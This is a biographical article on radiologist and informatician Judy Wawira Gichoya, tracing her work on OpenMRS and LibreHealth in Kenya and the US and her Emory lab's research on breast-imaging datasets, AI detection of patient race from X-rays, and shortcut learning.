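# Judy Wawira Gichoya: from medical informatics in Kenya to radiology AI at Emory University

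## How did a medical student in Kenya come to work on medical records software?

Judy Wawira Gichoya is an interventional radiologist and informatician at Emory University in Atlanta. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS*, she is an associate professor of radiology, co-directs the Healthcare AI Innovation and Translational Informatics (HITI) Lab and uses data science to study health equity. The biography in a newer event notice, Georgia Tech's *Georgia CTSA Lunch & Learn Series with Informatics Experts*, gives her title as William and Kay Casarella Professor of Radiology, but the notice's heading still lists her as an associate professor.

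Gichoya came to medical informatics as a medical student in Kenya, some years before she trained in radiology. Medical informatics is the study and building of systems that collect, organise and use health data. Much of the software she has worked on is open source, which means that anyone may read, use and change the code, and usually a community maintains it. Interventional radiologists use medical images to guide treatment through small punctures. For example, they may thread a thin tube through an artery to reach a tumour while watching the tube on X-ray.

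### Computing before medicine

She first used computers in a high school laboratory where more than 300 students shared ten donated machines. She recalled in GitHub's interview *Meet Judy Gichoya, Doctor and Developer* that one computing teacher covered the whole province and could spend only a few days a month at each school. She read ahead and helped the ten students due to take the final computing exam.

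In 2001 she enrolled at a college in Nairobi to learn accounting. A family doctor said technology would be more useful to her, so she dropped accounting and spent the money on IMIS, a course in technology and management. The course required a programming project in Pascal or Visual Basic. Few of the teachers understood programming, and she taught herself mostly from online tutorials. In 2002 she worked in the computer labs of Strathmore University, which had an internet connection, alongside friends who were also learning.

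She started medical school in 2003 at Moi University in Eldoret, in western Kenya. To help pay the fees, she worked evenings for a local company, where she assembled close to ten desktop computers a night and came to know hardware well. Accounts differ on how much she programmed in these years. She told GitHub that she kept programming and concentrated on Java, then a common language for large business systems. According to *A Doctor Learns How to Code Through Open Source*, a Linux.com profile, she had little time or use for programming until her clinical work began.

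### Paper records and the HIV clinics

Gichoya worked with patients and their files during her clinical years. In a 2016 interview, *Building an open medical records system for the developing world*, she described attending to hundreds of HIV-positive patients and thinking that there had to be a better way to organise their information. According to Linux.com, she spent most of her time on paperwork and went from one department to another to find laboratory results and other documents, because the hospital had no central electronic system for them.

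In *Experience Implementing Electronic Health Records in Three East African Countries*, Tierney, Achieng and colleagues call health care "an information business" because clinicians collect data when they examine a patient, record it in the chart, process it when they choose a treatment and pass it on in orders and letters. If a test result is missing, the doctor has to decide without it or order the test again.

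AMPATH, the Academic Model Providing Access to Healthcare, provided much of the HIV care around Eldoret. Indiana University, Moi University and the Moi Teaching and Referral Hospital formed it in 2001 and opened HIV clinics at the hospital and at rural health centres. A lecture given in Eldoret, *History of AMPATH Medical Record System (AMRS)* (2018), lists what each HIV patient's folder had to hold: notes from the doctor, nurse, nutritionist and social worker, lists of drugs and allergies, present and past measurements of the virus in the blood, X-ray reports and the date of the next visit. Some record rooms held 5,000 folders. Staff also copied much of this information by hand into Ministry of Health registers, sometimes six or more. The ministry received only the totals, so nobody there could look up how a particular patient had fared.

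AMPATH had realised early on that it would need a database. Gichoya says it began with an Excel spreadsheet and then moved to Access, Microsoft's desktop database program. Tierney and colleagues begin their account with the Access database, a set of tables linked by patient number and visit date. The United States Agency for International Development began to fund the programme in 2004, and by mid-2005 AMPATH had more than 15,000 patients who had made 50,000 visits, which was more data than Access could handle.

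Gichoya remembers the database running out of rows, but according to the Eldoret lecture it ran out of columns. Both could have happened, since every new visit adds a row and every new question on the clinic form adds a column. The column limit matters more for what came next, because a programme that keeps adding laboratory tests, drugs and diseases will eventually outgrow any table that has a column for each. The designers of OpenMRS found a way to do without such columns.

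### The origin of OpenMRS

AMPATH asked for help from the Regenstrief Institute, a medical informatics centre in Indianapolis. Two of its physicians, Paul Biondich and Burke Mamlin, came to Eldoret, saw the scale of the job and looked for partners. They found Partners In Health, a charity that was extending its own HIV records system from rural Haiti to Rwanda, and the South African Medical Research Council. In Gichoya's account, four physicians sketched the first data model on napkins in a café during a break at the Medinfo conference in San Francisco. According to FLOSS Manuals' *Our Response*, Ben Wolfe of the Regenstrief Institute became the project's first full-time programmer in late 2004. AMPATH switched the system on in February 2006, and sites in Rwanda and South Africa followed the same year.

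Two of Gichoya's interviews give the wrong founding date for OpenMRS. The GitHub interview places the café meeting "around 2007", and the 2016 interview places it at "MedInfo 2014", probably a slip for 2004. Both dates are too late, because the software was already running in Eldoret in February 2006. *A Platform for Innovation and Standards Evaluation* (Gichoya, Kohli and colleagues, 2018) dates the start of the project to 2004, as does *User Perceptions and Use of an Enhanced Electronic Health Record in Rwanda* (Fraser, Mugisha and colleagues, 2022), whose first author was one of the founders. *Adaptation of a web-based, open source electronic medical record system platform*, a paper on tuberculosis research, gives 2005. The difference may only be in what counts as founding, since Tierney and colleagues date the conversion of AMPATH's own system into OpenMRS to early 2005.

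### How the software stores a clinic visit

OpenMRS is built around a concept dictionary, a list of every question and every fixed answer that a clinic wants to record. In an example from OpenMRS's *Concept Dictionary Basics*, "blood type" is one concept and the possible answers A, B, AB and O are four more, so the question takes five entries. To record something new, a clinic adds a concept to the dictionary without changing the structure of the database, whereas in Access it would have had to add a column.

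The facts about a patient are then stored as observations. An observation pairs a question with its answer, for one person at one moment. OpenMRS explains this in its manual with an imaginary patient, Asaba, who arrives at a clinic where a clerk, James, creates her record and enters her telephone number. The nurse, Kissa, weighs her, writes 61.5 kg on a paper form and orders a pregnancy test. James types in the form, and the database now holds:

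- an encounter, which ties the visit to Asaba, the clinic, the form, the nurse who saw her and the clerk who typed it in;
- an observation within that encounter, with the concept "weight in kilograms" and the value 61.5;
- an order for the pregnancy test, which records only that the nurse asked for it. The result will come later, as another observation.

If Asaba changes her telephone number, the new number replaces the old one, but her next weight is added to the first so that a clinician can follow her weight from visit to visit. An X-ray report fits the same scheme as her weight, as a concept with a text answer. Gichoya later used this when she helped build a radiology information system.

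The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody has to maintain the dictionary. If three forms record weight under three different concepts, nobody can draw one graph of a patient's weight. AMPATH had this problem early on. Its users proposed 5,137 new concepts, 77% of them only once, according to *Concept Dictionary Creation and Maintenance Under Resource Constraints* (2007). Someone has to judge whether each proposal fills a real gap in the dictionary or is a duplicate or a misspelling.

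The other main feature of the design is its modules, add-on programs that a clinic can install or remove without changing the shared core. Fraser and colleagues counted 35 to 45 modules in a typical installation. A clinic that needs an entirely new one has to find a Java programmer. Gichoya explained in 2016 that the licence keeps work on the core platform open to all but lets companies sell their own modules, because the community hoped that local businesses would grow up around the software and support it.

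AMPATH's clinicians still filled in paper forms when Kenya held its disputed election at the end of 2007, according to *Delivery of HIV care during the 2007 post-election crisis in Kenya*. Drivers took the forms to Eldoret, where clerks typed them into the database, and the forms then went back to the clinics. The outlying clinics could not open the database themselves. The system also produced a summary sheet for each patient, but staff often could not file it in time, so the sheet in the folder was out of date. In October 2015, AMPATH first piloted a version that clinicians could use during patient visits. Its users hated it, and AMPATH did not get such a version working until 2016.

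Patients and staff benefited, but unevenly. Fraser and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Eldoret in which health workers who received printed summaries with alerts about children with HIV were four times as likely as others to take steps that were due, such as ordering a count of immune cells. Tierney and colleagues timed the work at clinics in Uganda before and after OpenMRS arrived. At Mbarara, which already had a small database, the average wait fell from 122 minutes to 88. At Masaka, which had never had electronic records, the share of the day that clinicians spent on patient care fell from 60% to 43%. Administration took up more of their time, though Gichoya had turned to software out of frustration with paperwork.

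### Joining the project

Gichoya found the OpenMRS group by asking people around her how they managed their patients' care. The Linux.com profile dates her start to 2006, three years before she graduated. She told GitHub that it was around 2007, during her clinical rotations. The evidence slightly favors the earlier date. In the 2016 interview, she said that a decade had passed since she first got involved, and she remembers AMPATH as only starting to explore OpenMRS at the time, which fits early 2006 better than 2007. According to the introduction to that interview, she joined only after medical school, but her own answers contradict this.

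Wolfe, the project's first programmer, came to Kenya to train people, and Gichoya found him inspiring. She told GitHub that she had no woman to look up to in the field. Her knowledge of Pascal and Visual Basic didn't help, because the founders had chosen Java, the language of Partners In Health's earlier system. Internet connections were slow and expensive, and there were few teachers. She relied on the project's chat channel, mailing groups and wiki, where an answer could take two weeks or never come, and she learned to search for questions that others had already asked.

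She graduated in 2009 with an MBChB (Bachelor of Medicine and Bachelor of Surgery), the standard first medical degree in Kenya. American institutions often write this degree as MD. Emory University's *Judy Gichoya* lists an "MD from Moi University", although an Emory news item uses MBChB. She did her internship at Kiambu District Hospital, according to *Member Spotlight*, a profile by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that doesn't give the dates.

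### The Kibera clinic

Gichoya has said that she worked on OpenMRS for three years without really knowing what open source was. She saw its value when she installed the system herself at a clinic in Kibera, a large slum in Nairobi. She bought some old computers, put OpenMRS on them and looked for someone local who could run it.

She chose Peter, a young man who worked as a helper at a local hospital and had never used a computer. As a condition of the installation, she helped him buy his first one. The project took longer than she had planned because he had everything to learn. At times she thought how easy it would be to do the whole job alone, but she kept working with him. In 2016 she still counted Kibera as her first and oldest installation. By then Peter had almost finished a degree in computer science and had opened a computer school in his home village.

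This date is also uncertain. According to the 2016 interview, she met Peter "eight years ago", or about 2008, when she was still a student in Eldoret. The Linux.com profile dates the installation to 2010, after her graduation, which fits better with the rest of her timeline.

Kibera is one clinic, and we have only her account of it, with no figures on patients or care. But evidence from the hospitals that Tierney and colleagues followed supports the same conclusion. Morogoro, in Tanzania, relied on an outside consultant. By June 2009 it had stopped using OpenMRS because its computers had failed and the consultant's contract had run out. It started again once it had support. Mbarara had a data manager on site who could program, and problems there got solved quickly. Money also mattered. Masaka struggled to pay for printing its forms, and research grants paid the data managers at all three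 Ugandan sites, so a trained local person may not be enough without a budget for the post.

In 2016, Gichoya said that the OpenMRS community had spent a decade under the motto "Write code, save lives", but that her experience had persuaded her "people before code" was better. Partly for that reason, she and several colleagues launched a new community, LibreHealth, the same year.

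## What did she build and study while training as a radiologist in the United States?

When LibreHealth started in 2016, Gichoya was a radiology resident at Indiana University and had been in Indianapolis for about five years.

### Training in Indiana and Oregon

She earned a Master of Science in health informatics at Indiana University-Purdue University Indianapolis from 2011 to 2012. During the same two years she held a postdoctoral informatics fellowship at the Regenstrief Institute, one of the founders of OpenMRS. She was a diagnostic radiology resident at Indiana University from 2013 to 2018. Most of these dates come from her profile on Ambra Health's RADxx site, written while she was a fellow in Oregon. Grady Health's *Doctor's Bio* also lists an internship at Indiana, so she seems to have done a second one after her internship in Kenya. That would explain why her residency dates span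 five years, since American radiologists normally do a year of general clinical work before four years of radiology.

According to *A Doctor Learns How to Code Through Open Source* (October 2016), she had one more year of residency, so she would have finished in 2017. The later date is more likely because she still gave Indiana as her address on papers published in 2018.

She then went to the Dotter Institute at Oregon Health and Science University in Portland for a fellowship in interventional radiology. The fellowship's exact years are uncertain, but it is unlikely to have begun before 2018. John Kaufman, one of her teachers there, later interviewed her for Cook Medical's *AI in healthcare and the future of medicine*. In the interview, she reminded him that she had struggled for about three months to get a needle into the femoral artery, in the groin, by feel alone. She kept hitting the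 bone, and when she finally asked about it, Kaufman told her that this was supposed to happen.

The RADxx profile is also the only source for three early awards. It lists the Google Anita Borg Award in 2012 and two awards in 2015, a Young Alumni Award from her informatics school in Indianapolis and the prize for best hackathon project at the annual meeting of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.

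Gichoya told RSNA that she chose radiology because of a need she had seen in Kenya. When her uncle had a stroke, the family had to drive two hours to the nearest city for a CT scan, then wait a week for the result. The country had only about 200 trained radiologists at the time. Doctors have to treat a stroke within hours, so a report that takes a week is too late to guide the first treatment.

### A radiology information system

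Gichoya told Linux.com that a patient with a bad cough would go to a large hospital once to be examined and get a date for a scan, again for the scan, and a third time for the report. Each journey could take three or four hours one way. She wanted software that would let the hospital and the local clinic exchange the paperwork electronically, so that patients would travel only for the scan.

Hospitals usually handle such paperwork with a radiology information system (RIS), software that manages imaging orders, appointments and reports. Commercial systems were often too expensive for poorer countries, or had no local support. In their 2018 paper on the software, Gichoya and colleagues found good open-source programs for patient records and for storing images, but only two for running a radiology department. One had no active community and the other had lost its support. Her speaker biography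 for LinuxCon 2016 calls her project "the first open source radiology information system", which is hard to reconcile with the paper.

She also worked on a smaller tool for AMPATH's radiology truck. OpenMRS's undated page *Radiology Orders* lists her and radiologist Marc Kohli as the module's developers. Staff had to type each patient's details into the medical record and then again into the imaging system, and each retyping risked attaching a scan to the wrong name. The module was meant to transfer the details automatically.

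The larger system grew out of an OpenMRS module that two students at the University of Cauca, in Colombia, wrote in 2011. Saptarshi Purkayastha, an OpenMRS mentor and later a frequent co-author of Gichoya's, supervised them. Gichoya became the project's maintainer, coordinating volunteers and planning the work. She told Linux.com that a developer from Austria did most of the coding for a time, with help from a Google intern from Cameroon.

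### From order to report

The third version, begun in 2017, was the most ambitious. Suppose that a doctor wants an MRI scan of a patient's heart:

1. The doctor orders the scan. The software saves the order in the format of FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data over the web. Any other program that follows the standard can read the order.
2. A scheduler picks an appointment slot, as in the first version. The software sends the order to Orthanc, an open-source image archive, using DICOMweb. DICOM is the standard that scanners use to store and send images, and DICOMweb makes it available to ordinary web programs.
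3. A technologist scans the patient and marks the study as complete.
4. A radiologist finds the study on a reading list, which several radiologists share and which shows how urgent each case is. The images open in a web browser.
5. The radiologist chooses a heart MRI template from RadReport, RSNA's online library, and fills in the fields. If no template fits, the radiologist types free text. A trainee can save a preliminary report for a senior colleague to approve.
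6. The software stores the report in FHIR format as the result of the order, so the doctor who asked for the scan can read it in the patient's record.

The templates, which were new in this version, follow a standard called MRRT (Management of Radiology Report Templates) that makes each one a web page with set fields. OpenMRS's *Radiology Reporting Enhancement* lists Gichoya as the main mentor for that work and Larry Ivange, of the University of Buea in Cameroon, as the developer.

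| Version | Years | Image archive | Image viewer | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011–2013 | Xebra | Weasis, which needs Java on the computer | Free text |
| 2 | 2014–2016 | dcm4chee | Weasis, or Oviyam in a web browser | Free text |
| 3 | From 2017 | Orthanc | Cornerstone, in a web browser | Templates or free text |

The team had to make some of these changes. Xebra's developers stopped supporting it, and after that experience Gichoya and colleagues began to check how active a project's community was before they relied on its code. In version 2, an order could fail to reach the image archive, and staff had little to help them find out why. The team chose to move to web browsers, which would give a clinic with no imaging specialist less to install and repair and let its staff look at scans on a tablet or phone. The drawback was that neither version 2 nor version 3 was compatible with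 earlier versions.

Standard vocabularies were another difficulty. The team left out the American procedure codes known as CPT because the American Medical Association charges for their use. As a resident, Gichoya (2014) had argued in a talk at an RSNA meeting, *The Evolution of Global Health Radiology Informatics*, that the society should help define suitable radiology terms for record systems in developing countries.

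According to the 2018 paper, hospitals and clinics in four countries had used the system. The paper doesn't name them or measure whether patients got their reports sooner, so there is no way to tell how much the software shortened the wait that had drawn her to radiology. It also counts three "major releases", although the third did not yet have a test version.

### The split from OpenMRS

Gichoya's main complaint about OpenMRS was that she had worked on the radiology system for a year and could not get developers to help, as she said in *Building an open medical records system for the developing world*. LibreHealth was to move development to the places where people used the software and put more effort into education. She also told GitHub that OpenMRS had failed to keep track of people who copied its code and developed it separately, and that no woman had reached its highest developer level.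 The 2018 paper adds that OpenMRS had grown without a clear system of governance and had set its priorities according to which organisations supplied the most contributors. This would put a radiology project run by volunteers at a disadvantage.

Gichoya was already using the LibreHealth name in August 2016. Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that provides a legal home for open-source projects, formally announced LibreHealth on 10 November in *OpenMRS & OpenEMR Community Members Announce LibreHealth* (2016). OpenEMR is another open-source record system, begun in 1998. Gichoya and Purkayastha sat on the seven-member steering committee with Michael Downey, formerly OpenMRS's director of community. LibreHealth started from a copy of the OpenMRS code, known as a fork, which the licence allowed. LibreHealth describes its Toolkit, the base for its other programs, as a fork of the OpenMRS platform,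 and the radiology system is a fork of the OpenMRS radiology module.

OpenMRS seems never to have replied in public, but its own documents qualify the complaint about governance. Its *Operations Plan*, a draft for 2016, has a section on governance structure, so the community was at least working on the problem in the year of the split. OpenMRS has since published a governance model with an elected project leader. The community also kept growing, by its own figures, and OpenMRS (2017) reported that it had beaten its 2015 results on nearly every measure.

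A week after the announcement, 18 members of the OpenEMR community wrote angrily to LibreHealth that they did not endorse the use of their name. They said the OpenEMR people named in the announcement were no longer active and had no right to speak for the project. The version now on Software Freedom Conservancy's website leaves out most mentions of OpenEMR and OpenMRS, probably because of this protest. The dispute had little to do with Gichoya, whose work had been on OpenMRS.

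### The radiology project today

LibreHealth is still active, but its radiology system appears to have stalled. Students at Carleton College who worked on the system in 2017–18 wrote that they couldn't wait for its first release. In June 2026, the LibreHealth project page still listed it as not officially released, with Gichoya as its maintainer. The user and developer guides had not been written. The three releases in the 2018 paper are hard to reconcile with this status, unless "release" there meant any code that a hospital could download and install.

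LibreHealth's development has moved away from radiology. As of April 2024, the latest change to its *lh-radiology-docker* code repository was from January 2022. In an undated list of 20 proposed code changes across LibreHealth, 18 were for newborn-care apps and one was for radiology. Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software, has supported several LibreHealth students. According to the programme, Gichoya helped to mentor one in 2020 who built a web app for labelling radiology images automatically. The successful 2022 projects in Google Summer of Code's *Healthcare for Humanity* dealt with premature babies and with recognising images in virtual reality. LibreHealth (2026) announced that Google had accepted it into the programme again, with Gichoya as one of three administrators.

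### The liver-cancer registry

Gichoya had more immediate success with OpenMRS in her own hospital. Indiana's interventional radiologists treated advanced liver cancer by threading a tube into the artery that feeds the tumour and releasing tiny beads of radioactive yttrium-90, which lodge there and irradiate the tumour from inside. The department wanted to know how its patients fared afterwards. She told GitHub that the department had looked for a solution for years, and that the options had cost a huge amount.

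She turned OpenMRS into a registry, a database that follows every patient with a given disease or treatment. The American College of Radiology already ran registries, but they collected fixed items such as radiation dose. The Indiana doctors wanted to find out what predicted survival, so they needed laboratory results, the stage of the cancer and where in the liver the beads had gone. They could add each of these to OpenMRS as a concept. They later planned to extend the registry to patients with end-stage liver disease, whom they treated together with the hospital's gastroenterologists.

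Registries can also affect a department's income. American providers had to send data to a national registry before they could be paid for lung cancer screening by CT (Gichoya, 2017). The Indiana registry used OpenMRS in a wealthy hospital for a job the software's founders had not designed it to do. Gichoya said in 2016 that the registry was informing patient care, but she gave no survival figures.

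### An early argument about AI

Near the end of her residency, Gichoya turned to artificial intelligence. *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (Gichoya, Nuthakki and colleagues, 2018) criticised claims that computers had reached human or "superhuman" performance in reading medical images. Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. The subtitle, "Superhuman meets natural stupidity", echoes a 1976 essay in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called for more self-discipline among AI researchers.

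Their main example was CheXNet, a neural network from Stanford University. Its developers had reported in 2017 that it detected pneumonia on chest X-rays as well as expert radiologists did. Gichoya and her co-authors named three mistakes in work of this kind and said they had made the same mistakes themselves.

One was to claim more than a model measures. CheXNet checked X-rays for signs of pneumonia, but a patient with a weak immune system may have pneumonia and a clear X-ray. A radiologist would also want to know whether the patient had a fever or had just come out of anaesthesia, since a collapsed part of the lung can look like pneumonia.

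Another problem was treating a radiologist's opinion as a yes or no while scoring the model on its probabilities. Radiologists also express doubt, but in words, such as by calling a finding "suggestive of" cancer.

They also objected to the labels on the training images. Software had extracted these from reports that radiologists write for other doctors. In intensive care, a radiologist may write only "stable", meaning that nobody needs to move the patient's tubes, and software can extract very little from that word about what the image shows.

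The authors had in mind the precedent of computer-aided detection for mammograms, which American regulators approved in 1998. A study of about 495,000 mammograms found no better outcomes with it. The software marked so many harmless spots that experienced radiologists spent their time dismissing them.

For their own experiment, the authors set up a contest between CheXNet and 19 volunteers, mostly from a journal club for residents and fellows. The volunteers judged whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia, and the dataset's labels served as the correct answers. A volunteer gained a point for being right when CheXNet was wrong, lost a point for being wrong when CheXNet was right, and otherwise scored nothing. The authors report 607 readings of 368 images.

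On average, the readers were right 53.26% of the time and CheXNet 50.75%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Both figures are close to chance, which suggests a problem with the labels or the task. The averages also give a volunteer who read one image as much weight as one who read 51. Counting every reading in the paper's table equally gives about 51% for the readers and 42% for the model. But the model did slightly better on the F1 scores in the appendix, which combine missed cases and false alarms, at 0.60 against 0.57. The experiment can't settle whether the readers or the model were better.

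Readers then saw the model's result after each answer, and the model learned from their answers. Most groups of readers improved by 6–8%, and the model's accuracy rose to 79.5%. The paper concludes that people and machines do best together, but the evidence for this is weak. The model saw some images again after learning from people's answers to them, so it may have partly memorised them. The study also didn't compare a group reading new images with the model's help to a group reading them without it. Some statistics in the appendix are impossibly large, which points to a calculation error.

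Gichoya and colleagues admitted that the study was small and that their scoring treated two wrong answers like two right ones. They didn't mention that the study repeated two of the mistakes they had just criticised. It made readers answer yes or no, and it treated as correct the labels that the team distrusted. The paper calls all 19 participants radiologists, but its appendix lists some of them as not doctors.

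The criticisms of labels and unfair comparisons have held up better than the experiment. The objection that the models are too narrow is weaker now than it was in 2018, when most of them looked for a fixed list of findings. In late 2025, Gichoya told Kaufman about newer "foundation models", which are trained on very large collections of data and which a radiologist could ask to describe a whole image. Her own research at Emory supported the warning about what a model learns from its training data, as she and her colleagues found that AI could tell a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray.

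## What has she done at Emory, and what has her lab found?

Winship Cancer Institute says Gichoya has been in practice since 2019, which fits a one-year fellowship in Oregon that began in 2018. The University of Utah's *The Double-Edged Sword* (2022) lists her as an assistant professor of radiology at Emory in February of that year. By 2023 Emory University School of Medicine listed her as an associate professor, and Winship's page still did after it was updated with papers from late May 2026. If Georgia Tech's notice is right that she holds the Casarella professorship, she was probably promoted to full professor after that update.

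### The HITI Lab

She co-founded the HITI Lab and runs it with Hari Trivedi, a radiologist who specialises in emergency and trauma imaging. Its full name varies between sources. Winship Cancer Institute's page on Trivedi has "Health Innovation and Translational Informatics", without "AI", and the medical school has used a third version.

In Endovascular Today's *An Interview With Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS, FSIIM* (2024), she described her work as building datasets, studying bias and fairness, testing algorithms in real hospitals, and training data scientists. Some of the testing is for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear medical software before companies can sell it in the United States.

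The lab built datasets first because the existing ones had gaps. A model may do worse on patients unlike those it was trained on. Jeong, Vey and colleagues (2022), in *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)*, wrote that public collections of mammograms contained very few African American women, who tend to have worse outcomes from breast cancer. Some collections also lacked detail. One had 640,000 mammograms from 86,000 women, but they were labeled only "benign" or "malignant", with no record of where in the breast the problem was. About 45% of Emory's patients are African American, so the lab was well placed to build a more representative dataset.

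### EMBED

The first version of EMBED covers women who had a mammogram at one of four Emory hospitals between 2013 and 2020. In the published paper, Jeong and colleagues report 3,383,659 images from about 116,000 women. In the preprint, 41.6% of the women were African American, 38.9% White and 6.5% Asian, and the race of 11.3% was unknown. About 3% had cancer.

Each image comes with the radiologist's description of the findings, such as the shape and edge of a lump or the pattern of calcium specks. If a woman had a biopsy or surgery, the dataset also includes the laboratory's diagnosis, sorted into seven groups by severity. Researchers can therefore check a model against the tissue diagnosis as well as the radiologist's opinion.

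Marking the position of each abnormality by hand would have taken a very long time. The team made use of a habit of Emory's radiologists, who circle a suspicious spot and save a low-resolution copy of the picture with the circle on it:

1. A student marked the circles on 450 of these copies, and the team trained a model to find circles on the rest.
2. Software matched each copy to its original mammogram. Many of the copies were mirror images.
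3. The software then transferred the position of the circle to the original.

The team checked 2,000 matches and found three errors. The method produced 40,826 marked regions, and software could link about 80% of them to a description and a diagnosis. The rest came from breasts with more than one finding, where the software could not tell which region went with which finding.

Like other hospital records, EMBED is incomplete because some patients leave the health system. Emory may not have the result if a woman had her biopsy elsewhere, and only about a fifth of the women had five years of follow-up.

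Gichoya told Endovascular Today that the lab spends so much time on datasets partly because converting a DICOM file into an ordinary picture loses information. A DICOM file contains the image and many text fields, known as metadata, about the scanner, the view and the settings, while a JPEG or PNG file keeps little more than the image.

The work on EMBED shows why image metadata matters. Mammograms include standard views and special ones, such as magnified close-ups. A neural network that looked only at the pictures told them apart 98.46% of the time, but a single metadata field gave the right answer for all 5,000 test images. Some pictures also came out pale after conversion because General Electric and Hologic scanners store brightness differently, and the software had to read the manufacturer's name from the metadata to correct this. Without the correction, a model could learn to recognise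 the scanner and perhaps, from that, the hospital.

The lab saved the metadata separately. Some corrupted files produced more than 2,000 fields each, so the lab kept only fields that appeared in at least 10% of files.

Researchers can use a fifth of the two-dimensional images for free through Amazon Web Services. AWS's *EMory BrEast Imaging Dataset (EMBED)* lists 110,000 patients and 60,000 marked lesions for the full collection, which doesn't match the paper. Isaac, Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2025) report in *Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED) v2* that more than 300 institutions use EMBED and that companies have used it to train or test several FDA-cleared models. The second version adds ultrasound and MRI and has 1,090,637 exams from 260,815 patients, although its title gives 1.2 million. It is less racially balanced than the first, at 40.3% African American and 28.6% White.

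The lab has three other collections, one of a million chest X-rays, one of knee X-rays, and one of intensive-care records. The paper on the knee collection, *The Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset*, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in March 2026.

### Can a computer tell race from an X-ray?

Gichoya told Cook Medical that in 2020, when COVID-19 had drawn attention to unequal health care, she started out believing that diverse datasets would be enough to solve bias. When her colleague Po-Chih Kuo, in Taiwan, suggested at an early meeting that the models could encode a patient's race, she told him he had made a mistake.

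Most radiologists had assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan. In July 2021, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint Gichoya co-wrote, reported that AI could. The Lancet Digital Health published the full study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), in May 2022.

The team used nine collections of images, four of them from Emory, and treated patients' self-reported race as the correct answer. The models had to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients in chest X-rays, but only Black and White patients in the other images.

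The study measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that scores how likely each patient is to be Black, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Images | AUC on new patients from the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
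| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91–0.92 | None reported |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87–0.91 | None reported |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | None reported |

Neck and hand X-rays have ranges because the paper gives two figures for each. The evidence is strongest for chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images from three separate collections. The hand X-rays came from only 691 patients.

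### The search for an explanation

The team then tried to find out what the models were picking up. They tested whether something already known to differ between groups could predict race as well as the images did:

- Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.
- Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 together with age. The mammograms themselves gave 0.81.
- The patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at best. On chest X-rays with no disease at all, the image model still scored between 0.91 and 0.95.
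- Bone density differs on average between Black and White Americans, and bone is bright on an X-ray. When the team removed the brightest parts of the images, the scores for Black patients were still 0.96 and 0.95 in two collections. Some bone may have remained, as the authors admit.
- Models that learned from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site also did well, so differences between scanners were probably not the answer.

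Age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of only 0.65. When the team trained a model on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC was 0.75, so disease may explain more than the other tests suggest. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set could also have lowered the score.

Next the team degraded the images. One filter removed fine detail and left blurred shapes, and another removed the shapes and left only fine texture. Models could still learn race from either kind of image, up to a point. Some of the texture images looked so empty that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

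The signal was also spread across the image. The team cut the X-rays into nine squares, and in most cases a model could predict race from a single square almost as well as from the whole image. It would therefore be hard to make a model "colourblind" by deleting part of the image.

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found a much weaker effect, with an AUC of 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest the difference came from the training method, since Jabbour's team had started with a model trained on other hospitals' data and adjusted only its last layers. Gichoya's team could not check this because they had no access to the earlier study's X-rays.

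### Does the result mean that race is biological?

The medical school wrote that the paper "set off a national firestorm". People argued about it on Reddit, and Gichoya told Cook Medical that some of the comments were thoughtful and others toxic. She and her colleagues had released their code so that others could repeat the experiments.

Gichoya says race is a social and legal category, which depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. In her view, a computer's ability to identify race from a chest X-ray doesn't make race a biological fact. According to the paper, there is more genetic variation within races than between them.

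The reply is sound but limited. A label can be social and still correlate with things that leave traces in the body, such as ancestry, diet, work and medical care. A model that predicts the label may be detecting any mixture of these. But the study can't rule out physical differences the team didn't measure, so it doesn't establish what the signal is.

Later research has narrowed the question but not answered it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well, but were less accurate on race and did not carry over well to another institution. The authors concluded that their models predicted race indirectly, through other characteristics that differ between racial groups. That may also be true of X-rays, although the characteristics that Gichoya's team tested were not enough to explain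 the result.

*Drop the shortcuts* (2024), which Gichoya co-wrote, reported that altering the training images made models fairer and less able to detect race. The signal may therefore be easier to weaken than the 2022 paper suggested. In late 2025 she said that researchers still had no single explanation for the signal. She now describes the finding more broadly, as evidence of "hidden signals" in medical images, which can also indicate a patient's age, diseases and future health costs.

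### From race to shortcuts

In the 2022 study, Gichoya and her colleagues trained models to predict race, but they did not test whether models that look for disease also use race. They acknowledged that they found no new disparities, but wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes. They based this claim on earlier research, including a study in which chest X-ray models wrongly called Black and female patients healthy more often than White and male patients.

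If a model did use race in this way, race would be a shortcut, a signal that helps predict a disease but is not the disease itself. Gichoya's usual example involves collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so a model can score well by detecting tubes. It will find patients whom doctors have already treated but may miss untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most. A model can also learn to predict pneumonia by recognising intensive care equipment, because more patients there have the disease.

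Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on patients' own reports of knee pain instead of radiologists' grades. The model explained more of the pain that Black patients reported, but according to Gichoya it also predicts race very well. This makes it harder to judge, because it might be detecting real damage that the usual grades miss or using race as a stand-in for pain.

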